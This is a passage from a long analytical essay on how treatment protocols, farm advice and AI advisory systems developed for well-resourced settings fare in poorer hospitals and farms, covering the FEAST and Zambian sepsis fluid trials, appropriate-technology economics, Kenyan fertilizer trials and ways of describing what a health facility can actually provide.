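Both trials show that the treatment did harm in the hospitals where it was tested. Almost nobody in either trial had intensive care, so neither trial can show that the lack of it was the reason. FEAST provides real survival rates for the right-hand column of the table of invented rates (89.5% with a bolus and 92.7% without), but none for the left-hand column.

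The best evidence for the missing-care explanation comes from the FEAST team's follow-up, *Exploring mechanisms of excess mortality with early fluid resuscitation* (Maitland, George and colleagues, 2013), in which reviewers classified each death without knowing which treatment the child had received. Failure of the heart or circulation killed 4.6% of children who had a bolus and 2.6% of those who did not, which accounts for about two of the 3.3 percentage points of extra mortality. Breathing failure killed 2.2% of children who had a bolus and 1.3% of those who did not, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

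The paper suggests that a bolus restores circulation quickly but may leave the child needing heart-supporting drugs and a ventilator. If so, the bolus starts a treatment that these hospitals could not finish. *Recommendations for fluid management of adults with sepsis in sub-Saharan Africa* cites a similar pattern in adults in richer countries, where pooled results from three trials showed that patients on the sepsis protocol needed more intensive care than others. However, the protocol itself may have prompted some of the intensive care admissions, and Maitland and colleagues present their idea as a possibility for further research.

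The fluids themselves may also have been harmful. *Effects of saline or albumin fluid bolus in resuscitation*, a later re-analysis of the FEAST data, concluded that chloride in both solutions had made the children's blood more acidic, which contributed heavily to the extra deaths. It also found that boluses impaired breathing and reduced the blood's capacity to carry oxygen, whereas the 2013 analysis had found little evidence that fluid overload or diluted blood was responsible. If the re-analysis is right, part of the remedy is a different fluid, and rich hospitals should change their practice too, because their ventilators might only have hidden the damage.

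Differences between patients are harder to rule out. The harm in FEAST was similar in children with and without malaria, and at every level of anaemia, despite concerns mentioned in *Causes of death after fluid bolus resuscitation* that children with malaria and severe anaemia had distorted the result. *Fluid Bolus Therapy in Pediatric Sepsis* notes that about 70% of the children did not meet the World Health Organization's strict definition of shock, so they may not have needed a bolus. But among the children who should have benefited most, those with severe shock or acidic blood and no breathing or neurological problems, 10% died with a bolus and 3% without.

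The Zambian patients were malnourished adults, nearly all with HIV, while FEAST excluded severely malnourished children and only 4% of those tested had HIV. The extra treatment still raised the risk of death by about 45% in both trials, which makes it somewhat less likely that a single disease was responsible. But both trials lacked intensive care, so comparing them does not separate the effect of the fluids from the effect of that lack.

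Trials in richer countries have not shown the same harm. Three large ones found no difference between the American protocol and usual care, though Andrews and colleagues point out that usual care in those hospitals already included early fluids. More recently, ARISE FLUIDS compared a larger volume of fluid with a smaller volume and earlier vasopressors. St Emlyn's *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial* reports that patients given less fluid did not spend more days alive and out of hospital. This fits the idea that extra fluid is less dangerous with good support. But Critical Care Reviews notes that everyone in the trial had already received at least a litre. The 51 hospitals were also in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, so both their patients and their equipment differed from those in Zambia.

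The theory of second best also assumes that the full protocol is best where a hospital can carry it out. This was uncertain for children. *WHO guidelines on fluid resuscitation in children* describes the evidence for boluses as largely expert opinion based on two case series at one specialist centre. Maitland and colleagues add that the two series covered 34 and 91 children, all of whom had survived long enough to reach intensive care.

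A rich-country protocol does not always fail elsewhere. *The Impact of EGDT on Sepsis Mortality* reports fewer deaths at a specialist hospital in Lebanon after the hospital introduced a protocol based on the American one. The study compared 145 patients on the protocol with 145 others but did not randomise them, so other changes at the hospital may explain some of the improvement.

For a doctor on a similar ward in Uganda or Zambia, the cause of the deaths matters less than the result, because the trials tested the decision that doctor faces. The cause matters more at a hospital that has some of the missing care, such as one with ventilators but no reliable supply of vasopressors, because neither trial shows whether boluses would be safe there. Combining trials can hide this problem. *Restrictive Versus Liberal Fluid Strategy for Initial Resuscitation in Sepsis* includes the 209 Zambian patients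 alongside 1,545 from European intensive care units and 1,563 from the United States, so an average across these trials would mostly reflect hospitals with intensive care.

### How many hospitals could follow the full guidelines

In much of Africa, hospitals can usually follow only part of a protocol. *Availability of critical care resources to treat patients with severe sepsis* (Baelani, Jochberger and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of anaesthesia staff at a 2009 congress in Nairobi. The survey asked whether each drug, machine and supply needed for the international sepsis guidelines was always available. Only two of 143 African hospitals (1.4%) always had everything, compared with 34 of 42 (81%) in high-income countries.

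This figure overstates the gap in practice, because lacking one rarely stocked drug was enough for a hospital to fail. The median African hospital could carry out 67% of the recommendations, although more than a fifth of these required no resources or were only advice to avoid something. Sixteen hospitals (11.2%) could carry out all the strong recommendations that had the best evidence.

The gaps were in the resources that matter most for the two trials. Of the African respondents who answered each question, 97% always had basic intravenous fluids, but only 72% always had a ventilator, 47% norepinephrine and 34% the means to measure central venous pressure. A hospital that followed as much of the protocol as it could would therefore often give the fluids without some of the supporting treatment or monitoring.

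Conditions at most hospitals were probably worse than the survey suggests. Few respondents came from the district and provincial hospitals that provide much of Africa's care, and the survey did not cover staff numbers or whether hospitals had enough equipment for every patient. The figures are also old and refer to the 2008 guidelines. But George and Maitland (2025), in *Fluid Resuscitation in Pediatric Cerebral Malaria*, write that ventilators and heart-supporting drugs are still not routinely available in African hospitals like those in FEAST.

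A protocol rewritten for local conditions can also fail. *Effect of a tailored sepsis treatment protocol on patient outcomes* reports that a protocol designed for one Ethiopian emergency department did not reduce deaths. The supplies it required were only sometimes available, and new trainees were not always taught how to use it. The researchers could not tell whether the protocol was ineffective or staff had been unable to follow it.

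### What a model would copy

Neither trial involved AI, but a model trained to copy what experts do in well-equipped hospitals would learn to recommend rapid fluids for patients like these, because that is what the experts did. If someone then deleted whatever a site lacks from the model's advice, the ventilator and the central catheter would disappear but the fluids would stay. Each remaining step would be feasible, yet together they would be close to the treatment that killed more patients in Zambia. To catch the problem, someone has to compare the expected results of whole courses of action at that site, including the shortened protocol and the care the hospital already gives.

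## What economics learned from technology made for richer places

Poorer hospitals have to use methods developed for better-equipped places. Similarly, most new machines and crop varieties come from rich countries, and since the 1960s economists have tried to explain why these often do less good elsewhere. They have estimated how much this mismatch matters in farming. In one of their field trials, the officially recommended package raised harvests but would have lost farmers money.

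### Why techniques improve near the people who use them

E. F. Schumacher's *Small Is Beautiful* (1973) popularised the idea of appropriate technology, meaning technology suited to the labour, capital, skills and environment of the place that uses it. Schumacher classified technologies by the cost of equipping one worker, using symbolic figures of £1 for traditional tools in a poor country and £1,000 for modern ones. A country with little capital could equip only a few workers to the modern standard, so he wanted engineers to develop a "£100 technology" that many people could use. Critics replied that this could become an excuse for giving poor people inferior equipment.

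Frances Stewart's *Technology and Underdevelopment* (1977) put more weight on what a technique requires besides capital. A modern factory needs a large market, trained managers, reliable suppliers and customers rich enough to want its product. The techniques that suit poor countries better are often old ones that nobody has improved for decades.

In a short 1969 article, *A New View of Technological Change*, Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz had already explained how such neglect could arise. They pointed out that people mostly learn about the technique they are using. A mill that improves its automatic looms may learn something about slightly simpler looms but almost nothing about weaving by hand. Economists had usually assumed that technical progress raised output for every way of making a product, whether it took many machines or few.

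Susanto Basu and David Weil built a model of economic growth on this idea in *Appropriate Technology and Growth* (1998). In simplified form, a country's output is:

y = A(k) · k^α

Here y is output per worker, k is capital per worker, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much extra capital adds to output. A(k) is how good the available techniques are for that amount of capital. Standard growth models treat A as a single number, so an improvement anywhere helps everyone who can copy it. In Basu and Weil's model, using a technique improves only the techniques that need a similar amount of capital, so a poor country may have free access to every technique and still gain nothing from progress in rich countries. Once it has saved enough to use the techniques that richer countries have improved, it can grow very quickly.

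Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti made a similar argument about skills in *Productivity Differences* (2001). Inventors in rich countries design machines for skilled workers, who are plentiful there. They have little reason to design for poor countries, where weak patent protection would limit their earnings. Less skilled workers in poor countries then do jobs designed for skilled ones, so output per worker is lower even with the same machines.

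In both models, free access to technology does not close the gap between rich and poor countries. The remedy in Basu and Weil's model is more capital, and in Acemoglu and Zilibotti's it is more training, or research aimed at the workers poor countries have. The same reasoning applies to treatment protocols, since doctors who refine a sepsis protocol in hospitals with intensive care learn little about treating sepsis without intensive care.

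### Crop pests as a test of the theory

These theories are hard to test with data on capital or skills, because low productivity may itself cause a country to lack both. In Harvard University's *Who Benefits from Technological Progress*, Jacob Moscona adds that economists have struggled to measure which technologies are appropriate where. Moscona and Sastry (2025), in *Inappropriate Technology*, avoided both problems by studying crop pests and diseases. A country's pests depend largely on geography, and breeders often develop new varieties to resist particular pests.

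American companies have put great effort into developing maize that is toxic to the corn rootworm, known in the United States as the "Billion-Dollar Bug". That maize works less well against the maize stalk borer, an African insect that destroys an estimated 10% of Kenya's crop each year.

In an earlier draft of *Inappropriate Technology*, Moscona and Sastry (2022) describe the method in detail. They began with a database of where every known crop pest and pathogen lives and which plants it attacks. For each crop and each pair of countries, they calculated how much the species that attack the crop differ between the two countries, and used this as the measure of mismatch. Two countries can therefore be well matched for wheat and badly matched for maize.

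Agricultural research favours the pests of rich countries. About a third of the world's patents in agricultural biology and chemistry mention a pest or pathogen by name, and pests and pathogens found in rich, research-intensive countries get far more attention.

Next they tracked individual plant varieties from the country that first registered them to every other country that later did so. Distance, language and wealth all affect how varieties spread. The theory predicts that if two countries share their wheat pests but not their maize pests, wheat varieties will move between them more readily than maize varieties, a difference that distance or language cannot explain. In their most cautious calculation, mismatch reduced the transfer of varieties by 30% for the median crop and pair of countries. Nearly all of the effect came from mismatch with the three countries that produced the most varieties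 of a crop, and mismatch with other countries made no detectable difference.

Output followed the same pattern. When a crop's mismatch with the leading research countries was one standard deviation higher, its output was 0.43 standard deviations lower. The result was similar after the researchers allowed for how well each country's soil and climate suited the crop, and it also held between states within India and within Brazil. Production also shifted when research did. After the Green Revolution, a drive in the 1960s and 1970s to breed better varieties for parts of the tropics, output grew more in places whose pests resembled those around the new breeding centres.

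To estimate how much this matters globally, Moscona and Sastry put their estimates, along with outside estimates of how supply and demand respond to prices, into a model in which farmers choose crops and seeds and inventors choose which pests to work on. They then calculated what would happen if knowledge about neglected pests caught up with knowledge about the pests of the leading countries. In the 2022 draft, this narrowed the gap between countries at the 75th and 25th percentiles of productivity by 15%. In the 2025 version, they attribute 15–20% of cross-country differences in agricultural productivity to inappropriate technology.

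The effects on transfer and output are more certain than this percentage, which depends on the model and on a scenario that the draft calls "intentionally extreme". Data on registered varieties are also missing for many African countries, although separate analyses of seed use in Africa gave similar results. If the estimate is roughly right, mismatched technology is a substantial cause of low farm productivity, but at least four-fifths of the gap has other causes.

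### Fertilizer advice in Kenya

Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture recommended that maize farmers plant hybrid seed and apply fertilizer at planting and again when the maize was knee-high (top dressing). On experimental farms, hybrid seed and fertilizer had raised yields by 40% to 100%. Yet in Busia, a fairly poor district in western Kenya, only 24% of farmers had used fertilizer in the past year. *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2008) tested whether following the advice was profitable on ordinary farms.

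From July 2000, a Dutch charity ran trials over six growing seasons with farmers chosen at random from lists of local parents. On each farm, field staff marked out three small adjacent plots and randomly assigned a treatment to each. One plot in each trial got ordinary seed and no fertilizer. In the early trials, another got top dressing only, and the third got the ministry's full package. Later trials compared the official dose of top dressing, one teaspoon per planting hole, with half and a quarter of a teaspoon. The charity paid for the seed and fertilizer, and its staff helped apply them and weighed the harvest. The farmers otherwise worked the plots as usual.

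The researchers then calculated the return over a season:

return = (value of extra maize − cost of extra inputs) / cost of extra inputs

| Treatment | Average rise in yield | Average return | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ teaspoon | 28% | 5% | −28% |
| ½ teaspoon | 48% | 36% | 24% |
| 1 teaspoon | 63% | −11% | −17% |
| Full official package | 91% | −39% | −49% |

The full package produced the largest harvest but the worst return. For every 100 shillings spent on it, the average farmer would have got back maize worth 61 shillings. The same money spent on fertilizer at half a teaspoon per hole would have brought back maize worth 136. A second half teaspoon costs as much as the first but added only about a third as much maize.

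The loss on the full package is well established, even though only 85 plots tested it, but the return on half a teaspoon could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 69%. The result for a quarter teaspoon is too imprecise to show whether that dose is profitable. Duflo and colleagues calculated these returns using the price of maize just before the next harvest, when it is scarce, because most of these families run out and have to buy more. A farmer who sold straight after the harvest would have earned less.

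The ministry's advice was bad for the average farmer in Busia, even though it was accurate about yields and may have been profitable for farmers who could provide the other inputs that the package needed. For the average farmer, the second-best action, meaning the one with the best expected result among those open to the farmer, was a smaller dose of one of the package's three ingredients. Nobody could have worked out that dose from the official guidance, and finding it took several seasons of trials on local farms.

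The study also found that farmers' education, income, land and past use of fertilizer did not predict who would earn a good return, though measurements from such small plots are noisy. Tailoring the dose to each farmer might therefore have achieved little. The larger gain came from judging the advice by profit on ordinary farms instead of yield on experimental ones.

In related work, the same researchers offered farmers full-price fertilizer with free delivery at different times of the year. An offer made right after harvest, when farmers had cash, raised the share using fertilizer by at least a third, about as much as halving the price. Free delivery when the crop needed top dressing had no effect. So an adviser that waits until the crop needs fertilizer may give sound advice that the farmer can no longer afford.

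### Whether AI farm advisers account for money and supplies

Farmers in several poor countries can now ask a language model for advice by phone, text message or app. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five such services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In one example, a bean farmer in Kenya calls to ask when to plant. The service transcribes and translates the question, determines that the answer depends on the weather, fetches a forecast and looks up planting advice for beans. The farmer hears a reply in Swahili five to eight seconds later. The services can also draw on soil maps in Kenya and, in some places, market prices. But no step in the sequence finds out how much the farmer can spend or what the nearest shop stocks.

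In a survey of more than 800 users, respondents were more satisfied than users of other digital farm services. But half of those who had not applied the advice said that the inputs were unavailable or that they lacked the money. The share may be higher among small farmers in general, since 30% of those surveyed had a university degree or other higher qualification. Collis and colleagues conclude that the advice often does not fit the farmer's circumstances, and that AI services will need to work alongside services that relieve shortages of money and supplies.

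One of the five services is FarmerChat, from the non-profit Digital Green. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, describe how Digital Green trains and grades models for it. Local experts correct the answers to real questions, and the developers break the corrected answers into single facts, such as how much urea to apply to rice and when. They then count how many of these facts a model's answer includes and check whether it contradicts any. Fine-tuning a small model on such facts raised the share it recalled from 26% to 50%.

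This is a good way to catch invented doses and banned pesticides. But a farmer who can afford only half the recommended urea needs a different answer, and counting facts from the full recommendation will not show whether the model can provide one. The experts also rate answers for accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and contextual relevance. Affordability might count towards relevance, but it has no rating of its own. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes a separate review of FarmerChat that checks whether advice reflects what farmers can afford, which inputs they can buy locally and how much labour they have. The review has reported only preliminary observations so far.

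Some newer systems aim at profit directly. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026) describes one in which language models propose sensible limits for irrigation and fertilizer each week, and an optimiser searches within those limits for the most profitable plan, with penalties for environmental damage. In simulations of 11 maize seasons in two regions of South Asia, its plans beat the official regional package every time. Average profit was 17% higher in the irrigated region and 23% higher in the rainfed one. No farmer has yet used the plans, and the most profitable plan may still cost more than a farmer can pay at the start of the season.

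The largest reported gains come from services that replace general recommendations with advice for individual plots. The World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, describes Virtual Agronomist, a service that covered 200,000 plots in seven African countries within a year. Its users harvested 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as their neighbours, and early assessments put their profits at 2.7 to 4.7 times their previous level. The report warns that farmers who sign up may already be better managers or have better access to inputs. In Ethiopia, a programme that gave more than 50,000 farmers fertilizer advice for each plot raised wheat yields by 38%, which the report presents as the clearest illustration of what farm-level advice can achieve. Higher yields alone are weak evidence that farmers are better off, since the package that raised yields by 91% in the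 Kenyan trials lost money.

Randomised trials should give better answers. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* registers a trial of FarmerChat in 600 Kenyan villages, which runs until March 2027 and will measure both productivity and income. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* registers a trial in 240 villages in northern Nigeria, which will record farmers' gross margin (revenue minus direct costs) and how much they invest in fertilizer.

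### How far the comparison with seeds holds

Acemoglu applied the older theory to AI in a 2020 article for Project Syndicate, where he called AI "a classic example" of inappropriate technology. His argument is mainly about jobs. Companies in rich countries develop AI to automate work because labour there is expensive, but most developing countries have plenty of cheap labour and little capital. Automation could therefore take away their main economic advantage.

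This concern is serious, but it does not apply to advice, because expert advisers are scarce in poor countries. According to the World Bank, a government farm adviser in Nigeria may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers, and in India the ratio is about one to 5,000. Software that does some of an adviser's work makes up for this shortage. Acemoglu's article itself lists information and training for farmers among the uses of AI that could help poor countries. The advice can still recommend something inappropriate in the older sense, for example if it tells a farmer with no savings and several idle relatives to buy herbicide instead of weeding by hand.

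Advice is also easier to change than seed. Breeders fix a variety's resistance to pests when they develop it, so a farmer with different pests has to wait for another variety. A language model can give one answer to a farmer with 500 shillings and another to a farmer with 5,000, at almost no extra cost. *AgroAskAI* (2025), a small test of one such system, found that many of the system's answers already gave options for both small and large farms, such as barrels or tanks for storing water. In terms of Basu and Weil's model, an adviser can in principle recommend techniques for any level of capital, whereas a machine is built for only one.

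The quality of those recommendations depends on what people have learned about techniques at that level, so the older theory still applies. If researchers have neglected the stalk borer, a model has little to draw on when a Kenyan farmer asks about it. A system that looks up answers in the ministry's documents would have repeated the ministry's unprofitable package, even if it had asked carefully about the farmer's circumstances. Digital Green's reviewers found that basic principles, such as nutrient balance, applied across countries, but that advice on pests, approved pesticides and planting dates needed local experts.

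The World Bank takes a position between Acemoglu's warning and the hope that advice will spread on its own. It argues that most developing countries do not need to build the most advanced models, because adapting existing ones costs far less. But it expects benefits only where local conditions support them. A farming chatbot has to reflect the country's agronomy, and a diagnostic app is of no use to a health worker who lacks a phone, electricity, an internet connection or training.

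Local agronomic data would not have helped the farmers in Collis and colleagues' survey who could not buy the inputs. A Kenyan project described in J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* will test how much of the problem comes from farmers being unable to buy inputs. Its pilot, which runs until January 2027, combines AI advice with a digital service that coordinates farmers and local agricultural entrepreneurs. The full trial will add a group that receives the advice alone.

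## Describing what a site can actually do

To fit its advice to local supplies and money, a system needs a site description, a record of what the site can do, in a form the system can use. The description can be as short as a country's name or as long as a list that staff update every day. A longer description takes more work to maintain and may still not show whether staff can deliver a particular service today.

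### Four forms of description

The description that is easiest to collect is a label such as "Uganda" or "low-income country", but it is a poor guide to any one clinic. Leslie, Spiegelman and colleagues (2017), in *Service readiness of health facilities*, used surveys from 2007 to 2015 to score 8,443 facilities in ten countries on the share of basic items they had, from soap and running water to insulin. Hospitals averaged 77%, and health centres and clinics averaged 52%. Differences within countries accounted for 91% of the variation among hospitals and 71% among the smaller facilities. The average health centre in Namibia (68%) was almost as well equipped as the average hospital in Senegal (69%). A system given only the country will recommend things that a village clinic lacks. At a good city hospital, it may withhold a better option that is available because it wrongly treats resources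 as scarce, a mistake called over-restriction.

A facility's level in the health system is more informative and is easy to look up where the ministry keeps a list. Kenya, for example, has six levels, from community services to national referral hospitals. *A rapid facility-level assessment of oxygen systems* (Ijaz, Lee and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,884 facilities in 39 low- and middle-income countries. Oxygen had been available without interruption for three months at 24.5% of primary facilities, 52.4% of secondary facilities such as district hospitals, and 66.8% of specialist referral hospitals. The level therefore helps predict whether a site has oxygen, but a system that assumed every secondary facility had an uninterrupted supply would be wrong about almost half of them.

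A facility's level mostly reflects what the ministry intends it to have. Sierra Leone's community health centres are supposed to have a laboratory staffed by a technician and an assistant. For *The “ready-to-hand” test*, Street, Vernooij and colleagues (2023) visited all 40 centres in one part of the country and found that none met the World Health Organization (WHO) criteria for a laboratory. Only nine had both a laboratory space and a permanent technician.

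An inventory of the items actually present avoids many of these errors, but a service usually needs several items at once. Staff at 14 of the 40 centres said they could test sputum for tuberculosis under a microscope. The test requires a spirit lamp and a Pasteur pipette, but only eight centres had the lamp and seven the pipette. An inventory can also understate what a site can do, because staff improvise. Some reused old specimen containers, which kept tests going but made the results less reliable.

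The fullest description lists services instead of items. For each service, it gives the effective availability (whether the site can deliver it now, with the necessary equipment, supplies, staff, power and follow-up), the delay and the cost to the patient. *Measures to monitor the implementation of Essential Health Benefit Packages* (Ahmed, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this with data from a 2019 survey of Malawi. It lists the essential inputs for 129 health services and counts a facility as ready to provide a service only if it had every input for that service. Of 563 publicly financed health centres and hospitals, 84% were ready to treat uncomplicated malaria and fewer than 5% were ready to manage chronic asthma.

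This method also identifies which missing item most reduces a service's readiness. For safe delivery, it was surgical scissors. But a midwife without surgical scissors still has to deliver the baby, so a site's description should separate items that a service cannot do without from those for which staff can substitute something else. It should also include delay and cost, which Ahmed and colleagues did not measure. About 60% of the facilities that Leslie and colleagues studied charged patients fees, including roughly half of the public ones.

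| Form of description | Cost to collect | Errors it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Country or income label | Almost nothing | Wrong about many individual sites, in both directions |
| Facility level | Almost nothing, if the ministry keeps a list | Treats what a site should have as what it has |
| Inventory of items | About $20 by phone, or $190 to $580 per visit | Counts items that are broken or useless alone; overlooks improvisation |
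| Services with effective availability, delay and cost | The same, plus clinical work to define each service and frequent updates | Goes out of date quickly; wrong if someone lists the wrong components |

*Phone-based monitoring to evaluate health policy and program implementation in Kenya* (Ashigbie, Rockers and colleagues, 2021) reports that collecting the availability and prices of medicines cost $19.73 per phone call to a facility, compared with $186.20 per interview in person. Interviewers visited some facilities unannounced within 24 hours of the call, and the answers on availability agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). *Design and implementation of a multi-country targeted health facility assessment* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader survey by the Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS,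 tuberculosis and malaria. That survey cost an average of $70,000 per country for about 120 facilities, or roughly $580 per facility.

### The arithmetic of effective availability

Suppose that giving a child oxygen requires a concentrator, electricity, tubing, a pulse oximeter (a clip that measures oxygen in the blood) and a trained nurse. Each is present 80% of the time. If the shortages are independent, all five are present together only about a third of the time:

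0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

An inventory would make this clinic look 80% equipped.

In practice, shortages often have a common cause. *Assessing the feasibility of solar-powered digital health infrastructure* covers 12 Kenyan facilities, and its survey found that power cuts interrupted electronic records at eight of them and disrupted refrigeration and laboratory work at six. Suppose that some common cause, such as a flood that closes the clinic, removes all five components 10% of the time. The rest of the time they fail independently, just often enough that each is still present 80% of the time overall. The service is then available about half the time:

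0.9 × (0.8 / 0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.50

If each of the five components is present 80% of the time, the child could get oxygen anywhere from 0% to 80% of the time. The figure is 80% if the components are always missing together, and 0% if their shortages never overlap, because then something is always missing. The description therefore has to record whether the service itself is available, or at least which components depend on each other.

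Common causes also change what a system should conclude from a single shortage. If shortages are independent, finding one component missing leaves the chance that another is missing at 20%, but in the example with a common cause, that chance rises to 56%. A system that learns the power is out should stop trusting its entries for everything that runs on electricity.

Survey percentages usually give the share of sites that have an item, not the share of time that one site has it. If 80% of clinics have a drug on the day of a survey, every clinic may be without it one day in five, or a fifth of clinics may never stock it. Ijaz and colleagues could partly distinguish these cases because they asked about the previous three months. They found that 41% of the facilities surveyed did not offer oxygen at all, and that 26% of those that did had been without it at least once in that period.

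### How often basic items are missing

Facilities rarely have every item on a list of essentials, even when they have most of them. In a 2018 survey of 152 Ethiopian health posts, *Health extension workers’ perceived health system context and health post preparedness* found that the average post had 58% of the essential medicines, but only 1% of posts had all of them. Just one of the 8,443 facilities that Leslie and colleagues scored had every item. No patient needs everything on such a list, so these figures overstate the problem for any one treatment.

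Oxygen is often missing where patients first seek care. *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, the 2025 report of a Lancet Global Health commission, found oxygen at 58% of general hospitals in low- and middle-income countries and pulse oximeters at 54%. It describes both as almost entirely absent from primary care. Ijaz and colleagues found oxygen at 37% of primary facilities, but their sample may have been better equipped than most because they deliberately included some facilities that received or expected Global Fund support for treating COVID-19.

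A site's electricity supply is hard to describe with a yes or no. *Reliable electricity to advance quality health care in low-resource settings* (Vinci, Kwong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that nearly a billion people depend on health facilities with no power or unreliable power. Measurements at 93 Nigerian facilities showed about two cuts a day, typically lasting six minutes, which a battery could cover. But the voltage was within 10% of its proper level only 27% of the time, and poor-quality power is one of the main reasons medical devices fail. The paper cites an estimate that 40–70% of medical equipment in low- and middle-income countries is broken, unused or unfit for purpose.

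A site with internet access may still lack other basic resources. *Assessing the Perioperative Capacity in the Republic of Zambia* found consistent internet access at 77% of 116 hospitals, but electricity, clean water, oxygen and ambulances were reliably available only a minority of the time. Many of these hospitals could consult an online system more reliably than they could give the oxygen it recommended. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, *Repositioning Primary Health Care in Sierra Leone* cites a survey of 72 facilities in which 82% had no internet connection provided by the institution.

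### A sample description

Here is a short description of an invented rural clinic, as it might look on 5 December 2026.

| Service or resource | What the site can do | Delay and cost to patient | Last entry | Refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Grid, with cuts most afternoons; solar panel runs lights and vaccine fridge only | – | 5 Dec, nurse | Daily |
| Oxygen | One concentrator, for one patient; stops in a power cut; no cylinder | None; free | 5 Dec, nurse | Daily |
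| Malaria rapid test | Available; 35 left | 20 minutes; free | 30 Nov, storekeeper | Weekly |
| Blood count | Sample goes to the district hospital | 3 days; $4 | 20 Nov, hospital laboratory | Monthly |
| Amoxicillin | In stock; 12 courses | None; free | 30 Nov, storekeeper | Weekly |
| Ceftriaxone injection | Out of stock | Private pharmacy, 1 hour away; $6 | 30 Nov, storekeeper | Weekly |
| Insulin | Unknown | Unknown | Never | Ask before advising |
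| Surgery | Not offered | Referral | 10 Oct, nurse in charge | Yearly |
| Staff | Nurse on weekdays, 8 to 5, trained to give injections and resuscitate newborns; no doctor | Visit costs $1; free under age 5 | 1 Dec, nurse in charge | When the rota changes |
| Travel to district hospital | 2 hours on a dry road, 5 in the rains; no ambulance | $15 for a hired car | 10 Oct, nurse in charge | Each season |

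The oxygen entry mentions the power cuts because the oxygen supply fails when the power does. A blood count is available, but the result takes three days, which is too late for a child who may have sepsis. The description should include prices, but the system has to ask each patient what they can afford.

Travel time is a better measure of access than distance. Ahmed and colleagues cite research in Malawi in which 94% of households lived within 8 kilometres of a health facility in a straight line. When researchers modelled walking time, they estimated that 66% had access.

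The refresh intervals are judgements about how fast each thing changes, not an official standard. Whoever sees a change first should enter it, so the storekeeper records stock and the hospital laboratory reports its own delays. The facility calls in Kenya lasted 31 minutes on average, which a nurse working alone could manage once a month but not every morning. The two daily entries in the sample should take her less than a minute.

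### Where the entries can come from

National facility surveys provide the broadest information on what health facilities can do. WHO offers countries a standard questionnaire, the Harmonized Health Facility Assessment, and the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) Program has long run a similar survey, the Service Provision Assessment. Such surveys often take place only every five to seven years, according to *Comparison of the results of in-person and mobile phone surveys*. Ahmed and colleagues' 2026 analysis of Malawi used data from 2019. Most surveys also visit only a sample of facilities, so they can provide a reasonable first guess at what a clinic has, but not a record of what it actually has.

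Funding has become less secure too. The DHS Program lost its US Agency for International Development support in February 2025 and has continued on interim funding. Brookings' *An ode to the Demographic and Health Survey program* reports that the cut halted Nepal's Service Provision Assessment. The Global Fund's survey, which covered 18 countries in 2024 and 2025, fills part of the gap. Phone surveys can also help. WHO recommended calling managers at 80 to 100 facilities two to four times a year during the COVID-19 pandemic, as *Assessing capacities and resilience of health services during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes.

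Essential medicines and diagnostics lists set out what a country's facilities should have. A developer can use them to decide which drugs and tests a site description needs to cover, but they don't show which of these the site actually has. Sierra Leone's package includes a rapid test for long-term blood sugar at community health centres, but none of the 40 centres had one. Apart from rapid kits, the most widely available laboratory test was the Widal test for typhoid, which is not in the package and misses many cases.

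Stock records are more current, if staff keep them up. Bekele, Boche and colleagues (2025), in *Inventory management performance of essential medicines in public health facilities*, compared stock cards for 12 medicines with physical counts at 20 Ethiopian facilities. The two matched 78% of the time, ranging from 95% for an eye ointment to 60% for the antibiotic doxycycline. *Drug supply management at first-level public health facilities* found that stock books in one district of Myanmar matched the actual stock only 14% of the time on average. The Ethiopian facilities reported to their suppliers about every two months, while the average stock-out lasted 24 to 44 days depending on the drug. A drug could therefore run out and be restocked between two reports without either showing it as missing.

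The local health worker may know things a database doesn't show, such as whether the concentrator is working this morning. Her answers need some checking, since staff in Sierra Leone said tests were available when Street and colleagues could not find all the equipment for them. It helps to ask about the equipment for a specific step ("Is there a lamp and a pipette?") instead of whether a test is "available". The system should also let her correct an entry during a consultation and save the correction with the date.

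### Old and missing entries

A facility may offer a service even if its reports don't show it. *Investigating rapid diagnostic testing in Kenya’s health system, 2018–2020* (Moturi, Robert and colleagues, 2023) compared a survey of 2,821 facilities with the monthly reports that facilities send to the health ministry. Depending on the rapid test, between 52% and 85% of the facilities that had it had reported using it at least once in three years. The lowest figure was for malaria, one of the most widely available tests. A system that assumed facilities without reports had no tests would therefore have failed to recommend malaria testing at almost half the facilities that could do it.

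The Malawian survey recorded "not applicable" for X-ray machines and oxygen cylinders at all 471 health centres, though the accurate answer was apparently "not available". An analyst who discarded those answers as missing data would have overestimated how many facilities had oxygen. The sample description therefore keeps "out of stock", "not offered" and "unknown" separate.

Entries also go out of date at different speeds. Take a drug that is typically in stock for 150 days and then out for 30, about as long as the stock-outs in Ethiopia. If it is equally likely to run out on any day that it is in stock, and equally likely to return on any day that it is not, the chance that an entry is wrong grows like this:

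| Age of entry | "In stock" is now wrong | "Out of stock" is now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4% | 20% |
| 1 month | 12% | 58% |

After a month, an "out of stock" entry is more likely to be wrong than right. Software that keeps the entry until someone corrects it will continue to rule out a drug that is back in stock. "Out of stock" entries therefore need rechecking sooner than "in stock" entries. An expired entry should revert to "unknown", with the site's usual availability as a guess (here, in stock five days out of six).

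When an entry is unknown or has expired, the system should first ask the health worker. If nobody can answer, the right assumption depends on what happens if it is wrong. If a treatment is safe only with a ventilator, as may have been true of the rapid fluids in the Zambian trial, the system should assume that there is no ventilator. A wrong guess about paracetamol only wastes a walk to the storeroom, so the system can go by how often it is usually in stock and name an alternative. Assuming that every unknown item is missing would deny patients treatment that the clinic could have given.

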